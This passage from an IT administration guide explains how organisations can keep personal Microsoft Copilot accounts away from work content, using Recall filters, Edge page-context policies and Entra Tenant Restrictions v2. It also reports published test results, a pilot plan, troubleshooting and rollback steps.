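The snapshots stay on the computer. According to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, neither Microsoft nor the organisation's administrators can view them, and the user has to confirm their identity to open them. Microsoft removes Recall from managed devices by default. Even if an administrator allows it, Recall saves snapshots only for users who opt in.

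Microsoft warns that if an organisation allowed Recall but filtered out the consumer Copilot app, the filter doesn't carry over to the unified app. The application ID is unchanged, but that doesn't preserve the filter, because Recall's filter identifies an app by its Windows ID or program file name.

To restore the filter, an administrator should:

1. Open the policy called "Set a list of apps to be filtered from snapshots for Recall".
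2. Add the new Copilot app's program name or Windows ID, with a semicolon between entries.
3. If people also use Copilot in a browser, add its web address to the matching policy for websites.
4. Restart the devices so that the change takes effect.
5. Open Copilot and check that the Recall icon near the clock has a filter badge.

These policies work only on the Enterprise and Education editions of Windows. The website filter also needs a supported browser, and it covers only the tab the user is looking at.

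Recall has other safeguards, but they don't replace the app filter. By default, it doesn't save a snapshot when it detects potentially sensitive information. Microsoft is also testing DLP for Recall, which can keep sensitive files, labelled emails and some Teams conversations out of snapshots. The DLP feature's list of supported content doesn't include Copilot chats.

Employees who use work Copilot on their own Copilot+ PC have to set the filter themselves, by adding the app under "Recall & snapshots" in the Windows privacy settings. Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* also explains how to delete all saved snapshots of an app, which is worth doing if Recall has already captured work chats.

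### Web pages open in Edge

Edge lets people keep separate browser profiles for work and personal use, but someone signed in to Edge with a work account can still be signed in to Copilot in the side pane with a personal one. If they ask for a summary of the open page, personal Copilot may read it, even if it is an internal company page. This is easy to overlook because the user doesn't have to copy or paste anything.

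It shouldn't happen often. Microsoft says that signing in to a work profile normally signs the user in to Copilot with the same account.

Two Edge policies with similar names control whether Copilot can read pages in a work profile:

- CopilotPageContext applies when the user is signed in to Copilot with a personal account.
- EdgeEntraCopilotPageContext applies when they are signed in to Copilot with a work or school account.

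An administrator who disables only the second policy stops work Copilot from reading pages but may leave personal Copilot able to do so. This mistake is easy to make because the full name of CopilotPageContext refers to "Microsoft Entra ID profiles", which means the Edge profile, not the Copilot account. Microsoft explained this in one version of its policy page but has since removed the reference to personal Copilot accounts from the description.

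If an administrator doesn't configure the CopilotPageContext policy, Copilot can read pages by default outside the EU but not inside it. Users can change this default in Edge's settings. Disabling the policy stops Copilot from reading pages and from opening automatically alongside Microsoft 365 links. The policy covers Edge on Windows and Mac, but not on phones.

CopilotPageContext doesn't stop users from copying text from a page into Copilot. For sensitive pages, administrators can add data loss prevention (DLP) in Edge for Business, which stops Copilot from summarising a protected page and users from copying its text. Microsoft describes this protection in its guide to using Copilot at work, so administrators should also test it with a personal account.

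### Which control applies

Organisations can block personal sign-in on managed devices to keep personal Copilot away from work content. The table lists narrower controls for those that still allow personal accounts.

| Case | What crosses | Control |
|---|---|---|
| An employee uses a home subscription on a work document | Access to Copilot; the personal account gets no access to the file | "Multiple account access to Copilot for work documents" in Cloud Policy |
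| An employee pastes or uploads work material into a personal chat | The text or file | DLP on managed devices, and checking the active account first |
| Recall saves a picture of a Copilot chat | An image of the chat, which stays on the computer | Recall's app and website filters, or turning Recall off |
| Personal Copilot reads a page in a work Edge profile | The contents of the page | CopilotPageContext, with DLP for sensitive pages |

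## Blocking personal accounts on managed devices

Administrators can no longer block personal Copilot by blocking its old consumer addresses, because personal Copilot now shares copilot.cloud.microsoft with work Copilot. Before the merger, Microsoft listed the old addresses for administrators as copilot.microsoft.com, bing.com/chat, bing.com/copilotsearch, copilot.com and copilot.ai.

A company that still blocks copilot.com may be keeping out its own staff, because people can start there with either a personal account or a work or school account.

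Even before the merger, Microsoft advised administrators against filtering addresses to manage Copilot Chat. It said it couldn't support this approach because filtering had unpredictable results and could break other apps. Microsoft's *MC1462915* (2026), the notice about the address redirect, recommends Tenant Restrictions as "the targeted control" for personal accounts.

### Settings that don't block personal accounts

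Copilot itself has no switch for personal accounts. Microsoft (2026) publishes a list of the policies administrators can set for the Copilot desktop app, dated 18 August 2026. It has three entries:

- **BrowsingEnabled** controls whether people can browse the web inside the app.
- **ComponentUpdatesEnabled** controls updates to parts of the app.
- **CopilotCoworkToolActionsEnabled** controls whether Cowork can take actions for the user.

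On 21 November, the list still had the same date and the same three policies. Even if Microsoft adds a policy for personal accounts to the list, it may cover only the desktop app, not the website.

Other settings are easy to mistake for a block. An administrator who tried to block personal Copilot through Integrated Apps would remove the approved version and probably leave the personal one working.

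In April, Microsoft's *MC1289507* (2026) introduced the RemoveMicrosoftCopilotApp policy, which uninstalls the former consumer app. The policy works only if the Microsoft 365 Copilot app is also on the device, the user didn't install the consumer app themselves, and nobody has opened the consumer app for 28 days. Someone who opened it every day would therefore have kept it.

Copilot's advice can also mislead administrators. When Adam Fowler IT asked the Copilot in the admin center how to block personal accounts, it described a nonexistent "Account Type" field in Conditional Access, Entra's system of sign-in rules.

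### How Tenant Restrictions works

Tenant Restrictions is an identity control, so it applies to Microsoft sign-ins in general and not just to Copilot. The current version is Tenant Restrictions v2. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* explains the process, which for a personal account goes like this:

1. An employee opens Copilot on a company laptop and tries to sign in with a personal account.
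2. The laptop or the company's network adds two identifiers to the sign-in request. One is the organisation's tenant ID, and the other is the ID of its policy.
3. Microsoft's sign-in service uses the identifiers to look up the policy.
4. If the policy doesn't allow the account, the sign-in fails.

The policy has no effect until a device or network adds those identifiers. The employee can still sign in to the personal account at home on their own computer. Sign-ins to the organisation's own tenant are also unaffected.

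Personal accounts don't belong to any organisation, so Entra treats all of them as a single outside tenant with this ID:

`9188040d-6c67-4c5b-b112-36a304b66dad`

Blocking that ID blocks every personal Microsoft account. The policy can exempt particular apps but not particular people. For example, an organisation can let employees use personal accounts only for the training site Microsoft Learn.

The block should also apply to people who use Google or Apple credentials, because Microsoft describes these as another way to sign in to a Microsoft account. Neither published test below mentions trying this.

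### Setting up the policy

An organisation first has to decide whether to block all outside accounts except those it lists, or block only personal accounts.

Blocking everything is stricter, but it also affects people with a legitimate second work account. The teacher with accounts at two universities couldn't use the second account on the first university's laptop unless an administrator had allowed that tenant. An organisation concerned only about personal Copilot can avoid this by blocking just the personal-account ID.

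The organisation needs Microsoft Entra ID P1 or P2, two paid versions of Entra. An administrator then:

1. Signs in to the Microsoft Entra admin center as a Security Administrator.
2. Opens Entra ID, then External Identities, then Cross-tenant access settings.
3. On the "Default settings" tab, selects "Edit tenant restrictions defaults". If there is no policy yet, they select "Create policy".
4. Copies the tenant ID and policy ID, which the devices or network will need.
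5. Chooses "Allow access" or "Block access" for outside accounts. To block everything, they have to choose "Block access" for both users and applications.
6. On the "Organizational settings" tab, adds any exceptions. To treat personal accounts differently from the default, they add the ID above as an organisation and customise its tenant restrictions.

Some employees may not need a second account. If a partner organisation invites them as guests, they can open its files with their own work account, which the policy doesn't restrict.

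Microsoft says the policy doesn't block some sign-ins, including "passthrough authentication", in which an app uses Entra to sign in people with personal accounts. Microsoft gives Office.com as an example, which is a concern because the Copilot app grew out of the Office app. The policy worked in published tests of the Copilot desktop app, but the published results don't include the website, so administrators should test the policy on both.

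The policy also doesn't cover personal OneDrive, so an employee who can't open personal Copilot may still be able to upload a work file to onedrive.live.com. Microsoft suggests blocking that address at the proxy.

### Three ways to enforce it

Administrators can add the identifiers to sign-in requests through Global Secure Access, a company proxy or a Windows device policy.

| | Global Secure Access | Company proxy | Windows device policy |
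|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, besides Entra ID P1 or P2 | Global Secure Access | No other Microsoft licence listed, but the organisation needs a suitable proxy | No other Microsoft licence listed |
| Effort | Small if the organisation already uses it, otherwise a large project | Large, because the proxy has to decrypt sign-in traffic | Small, unless the organisation also has to cover Chrome and Firefox |
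| Devices covered | Any device with the client, or on a connected office network | Devices that send their sign-in traffic through the proxy | Managed computers with Windows 10 or 11 |
| Maturity | Generally available for sign-ins | Generally available for sign-ins | Preview |

**Global Secure Access** is Microsoft's service for routing and controlling network traffic. It can work through a client program on each device or through a connection from a whole office network. Microsoft calls the option of using this service universal tenant restrictions.

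Fowler reports that the licence comes with Entra Suite, which Microsoft 365 E5 now includes, but considers the service a large project to take on just for this. Microsoft's *Protect M365* rates the effort as medium and the effect on users as high. The two ratings are compatible, because most of the work is in introducing the service. An organisation that already has it needs to:

1. Turn on the Microsoft traffic profile and set the Entra addresses to "Tunnel", so that sign-ins go through the service.
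2. Open Global Secure Access, then Settings, then Session Management.
3. On the "Universal Tenant Restrictions" tab, turn on "Enable Tenant Restrictions for Microsoft Entra ID and Microsoft Graph".

Microsoft's documentation is now less clear about whether this option covers personal accounts. The main guide, *Global Secure Access and Universal Tenant Restrictions* (2026), explicitly said that it did until July, when Microsoft shortened the guide and removed the statement. The guide now refers to applications that Entra ID protects, though a Microsoft *Tutorial* (2026) from June still mentions Microsoft accounts. Microsoft may only have been tidying the text, but administrators should test the option with a personal account before they pay for licences.

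**A company proxy** can add the identifiers in a header, a line of extra information attached to each request. The proxy has to decrypt requests to four Microsoft sign-in addresses, including login.live.com, and add the sec-Restrict-Tenant-Access-Policy header to them. Microsoft supports decryption for this purpose, but some devices don't allow it.

Organisations that used the first version of Tenant Restrictions may already send login.live.com an older header with the value "restrict-msa", which blocks personal accounts. They have to remove this header when they move to the new version, which conflicts with it.

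**The Windows device policy** puts the tenant ID and policy ID on each computer. Administrators can deploy it with Intune or Group Policy, an older Windows system for managing settings. It is the easiest option to try, but Microsoft calls it a "partial solution". It covers Edge and apps that use Windows' own networking, but not Chrome or Firefox.

An employee who can't sign in through the Copilot app could therefore still sign in through Chrome. An administrator can prevent this by removing browsers other than Edge or by using two more Windows tools. App Control for Business marks the apps that may connect to Microsoft's services, and a Windows Firewall setting blocks the rest. Employees who use Chrome for work email or work Copilot would then have to switch to Edge.

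The August 2026 edition of Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* for its cloud in China still lists the Windows option as a preview. In May, Microsoft also called the option a temporary solution until Global Secure Access could do more, but the August edition leaves that out. Microsoft therefore seems less likely to withdraw the option soon, though the August edition doesn't announce a general release.

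### What the tests found

Fowler tested the Windows option in August 2026, after Microsoft told administrators they could "continue to limit" personal accounts with Tenant Restrictions. He blocked the personal-account ID in Entra and entered the tenant and policy IDs in Group Policy on a Windows computer.

Personal sign-ins then failed without a clear explanation. Apps showed vague errors, repeatedly asked for the password, or went into a loop. Copilot behaved in much the same way. Fowler concluded that Microsoft's statement was technically correct, but doubted that administrators reading it would expect the work involved or the poor experience for users.

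In *Restricting the new Copilot desktop app with Entra ID Tenant Restrictions*, systems engineer Asböck (2026) reported a second test on 2 September. Asböck used Intune to deploy the policy to a small group of Windows computers with the new Copilot desktop app. The policy blocked all outside accounts except those from a few approved tenants.

| Account | What happened in the Copilot app |
|---|---|
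| Work account from an approved tenant | Copilot switched to it |
| Work account from another tenant | A clear message explained that a policy had blocked access |
| Personal account | A sign-in loop or a vague error |

The Windows policy doesn't cover Chrome, and the new Copilot app uses the same Chromium code as Chrome. Asböck's test shows that the policy can still block personal accounts in the app.

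Asböck found two kinds of loop. In one, a second window behind the app required the user to select OK, and closing that window ended the loop. The other affected people whose personal sign-in was already stored on the computer, because Copilot kept trying to load their information. They had to quit the app from the taskbar and reopen it. The error remained, but they could then switch to an approved account.

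Changes to the settings for personal accounts were also slow to take effect, whereas changes for other organisations usually reached devices quickly. Asböck advises waiting at least 12 hours after any change to the personal account settings. An administrator who tests sooner could wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't work.

The policy affected sign-in well beyond Copilot:

- **Teams** and the previous Microsoft 365 Copilot app.
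- **Outlook**, both new and classic. An employee who reads private Outlook.com mail there could lose access to it.
- **Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote.** Employees who add a personal account to use their home subscription on work documents would probably lose that option too.
- **Edge**, including personal browser profiles.

Asböck also lost access to some settings for Azure apps in other tenants, even though the policy allowed those tenants. This problem mainly affects administrators who manage several tenants.

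Both tests used the preview option on Windows, and Asböck had read Fowler's post, so the evidence is limited. But in both, the policy stopped personal sign-ins without giving users a clear explanation. Microsoft may have improved the message since September.

### Blocking only Copilot

Some organisations may want to block personal Copilot but still let employees read their private email. The policy's app settings might make this possible. Asböck found that Copilot uses two application IDs in Entra:

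- `0ec893e0-5785-4de6-99da-4ed124e5296c`, for an application called OfficeHome, which includes the desktop app.
- `c0ab8ce9-e9a0-42e7-b064-33d422df41f1`, for Microsoft 365 App Catalog Services, which includes Copilot Chat.

Asböck used these two IDs to let people from other approved tenants open only Copilot. An administrator could try the opposite for personal accounts by blocking them and allowing everything else. Neither Asböck nor Fowler reports testing this, and both applications may include more than Copilot, so it is worth trying on a test computer before promising it to staff.

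### Running a pilot

Asböck warns administrators to start with a small group of devices. With the Windows option, a pilot could go like this:

1. Ask staff which outside accounts they use for work, and decide which tenants to allow.
2. Create the policy in Entra.
3. In Intune, open or create a configuration profile for the test devices. Search for "Tenant Restrictions", turn it on and enter the tenant ID and policy ID.
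4. Wait for the devices to receive the setting. If you have changed anything for personal accounts, wait at least 12 hours.
5. Try a work account, an approved partner account and a personal account in the Copilot app.
6. Try the personal account again at copilot.cloud.microsoft in Edge, Chrome and Firefox. Try one that uses Google or Apple credentials as well.
7. Check Teams, Outlook and the Office programs, including on a computer where someone had already signed in with a personal account.
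8. Tell staff and the help desk what will happen before adding more devices.

The last step is important because users can't tell from the error that a company rule caused it. A short notice could read: "You can't use personal Microsoft accounts on company laptops. If Copilot keeps asking you to sign in, close and reopen it, then choose your work account."

### Finding the cause of a problem

When a sign-in fails, an administrator first needs to know whether Tenant Restrictions caused it. On a Windows computer with the device policy, they can check three things:

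- **The event log.** In Event Viewer, open Applications and Services Logs, then Microsoft, Windows, TenantRestrictions and Operational.
- **The registry**, where Windows stores its settings. If the policy has arrived, it appears under `HKLM\SOFTWARE\Policies\Microsoft\Windows\TenantRestrictions\Payload`.
- **The Microsoft Cloud Identity Service.** Asböck suggests restarting this Windows service if the policy causes problems.

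Entra's sign-in logs can help administrators identify other organisations whose accounts are being blocked. Asböck searched them for failed sign-ins with "A tenant restrictions policy" in the description. Each entry includes the tenant ID and the app ID. An administrator can find the organisation's name by pasting the tenant ID into the "Add organization" box in Entra.

This can reveal a business account that the organisation forgot to allow. For example, if several people in the sales team fail to reach the same tenant, it may belong to a customer they work with.

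### Rolling it back

The quickest way to undo the Windows option is to remove it from the devices:

1. Turn off the Tenant Restrictions setting in the Intune profile.
2. On the affected computer, open Settings, then Accounts, then "Access work or school".
3. Open the "Connected by" entry, select Info and start a sync.

To lift the restriction, an administrator can turn off the switch that applies it in Global Secure Access or, with a proxy, remove the header. In Asböck's tests, this always worked immediately. Allowing personal accounts in Entra instead could take 12 hours or more, so it is a poor choice in an emergency.

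### What each method covers in a company with 600 devices

A company manages all its computers, which are 400 Windows laptops and 60 Macs. It doesn't manage its employees' 140 personal phones. Its office proxy can decrypt sign-in traffic from the computers, but doesn't handle their traffic when employees work from home.

| Method | Windows laptops | Macs | Phones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows device policy | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
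| Global Secure Access client on managed computers | 400 | 60 | 0 | 460 |
| Company proxy, in the office | 400 | 60 | 0 | 460 |
| Company proxy, at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Windows policy covers two-thirds of the devices, but not every browser on them. If 150 of the laptops also have Chrome or Firefox, only 250 are fully covered until the company removes those browsers or sets up the firewall. People can still use personal accounts on the 60 Macs.

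Global Secure Access covers all 460 computers wherever people work, assuming it blocks personal accounts, as Microsoft used to say it did, and the laptops meet its requirements. In December 2025, the Windows client needed a computer joined to the organisation's tenant, not just registered with Entra, according to entra-doc-diff.pages.dev's *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025).

The proxy covers the same 460 computers, but only in the office. If employees work from home two days a week, they can use personal Copilot on those days. The Macs need an operating system released after 2022, because Microsoft doesn't support decrypting their sign-ins alongside its Apple sign-in plug-in on older versions.

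None of these methods covers the 140 phones as the company has set them up. The company could connect its office network to Global Secure Access, which might cover phones on the office Wi-Fi but not those using mobile data.

Microsoft is also testing Global Secure Access on employees' own devices. According to *Bring Your Own Device* (2026), employees register their devices through Microsoft's Company Portal app, and administrators turn on the profile for private traffic. Tenant Restrictions requires the separate profile for Microsoft traffic, so it is unclear whether this preview would block personal Copilot. Employees would also have to agree to install the software on their own phones.

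For most companies like this one, it makes sense to start with the Windows policy and then deal with Chrome. Buying Global Secure Access to cover 60 more computers is hard to justify unless the company also wants it for other reasons. On the phones, limiting which work files people can open would work better than trying to block an app they own.

### Whether to block personal accounts

Blocking personal accounts prevents accidents in the Copilot app more reliably than labels, colours or training, because employees can't paste work material into an account they can't open. Labels and colours help only if people look at them, and the effects of training fade over time.

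Blocking personal Microsoft accounts doesn't block ChatGPT or other services with their own sign-in. Employees who want a personal AI tool can still open one of these in a browser, where the company may have even less control. A company should therefore offer a good work Copilot before it blocks personal accounts, or at least at the same time.

Blocking may also cut employees off from private email in Outlook or personal notes in OneNote, which have little to do with the risk, and the help desk will have to explain the sign-in loops. In a small firm with little confidential material, blocking could cause more problems than it prevents.

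The alternative is to allow personal accounts and rely on training and data loss prevention monitoring. This is less disruptive, and the monitoring can cover other AI tools too, but some sensitive material will get through. Staff should know about the monitoring before they use a personal account for anything private.

Administrators can choose which Windows computers receive the Tenant Restrictions policy, but the policy can't treat one person's Microsoft account differently from another's. The company in the example could apply it to 40 laptops in payroll and legal, and rely on training and monitoring for the other 360. Fewer computers would then be affected if the preview feature caused problems.

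Schools have a stronger reason to block personal accounts on the laptops they give to pupils, because the schools' age settings don't cover those accounts. They should still run a pilot first, since a sign-in loop at the start of a lesson could affect a whole class.
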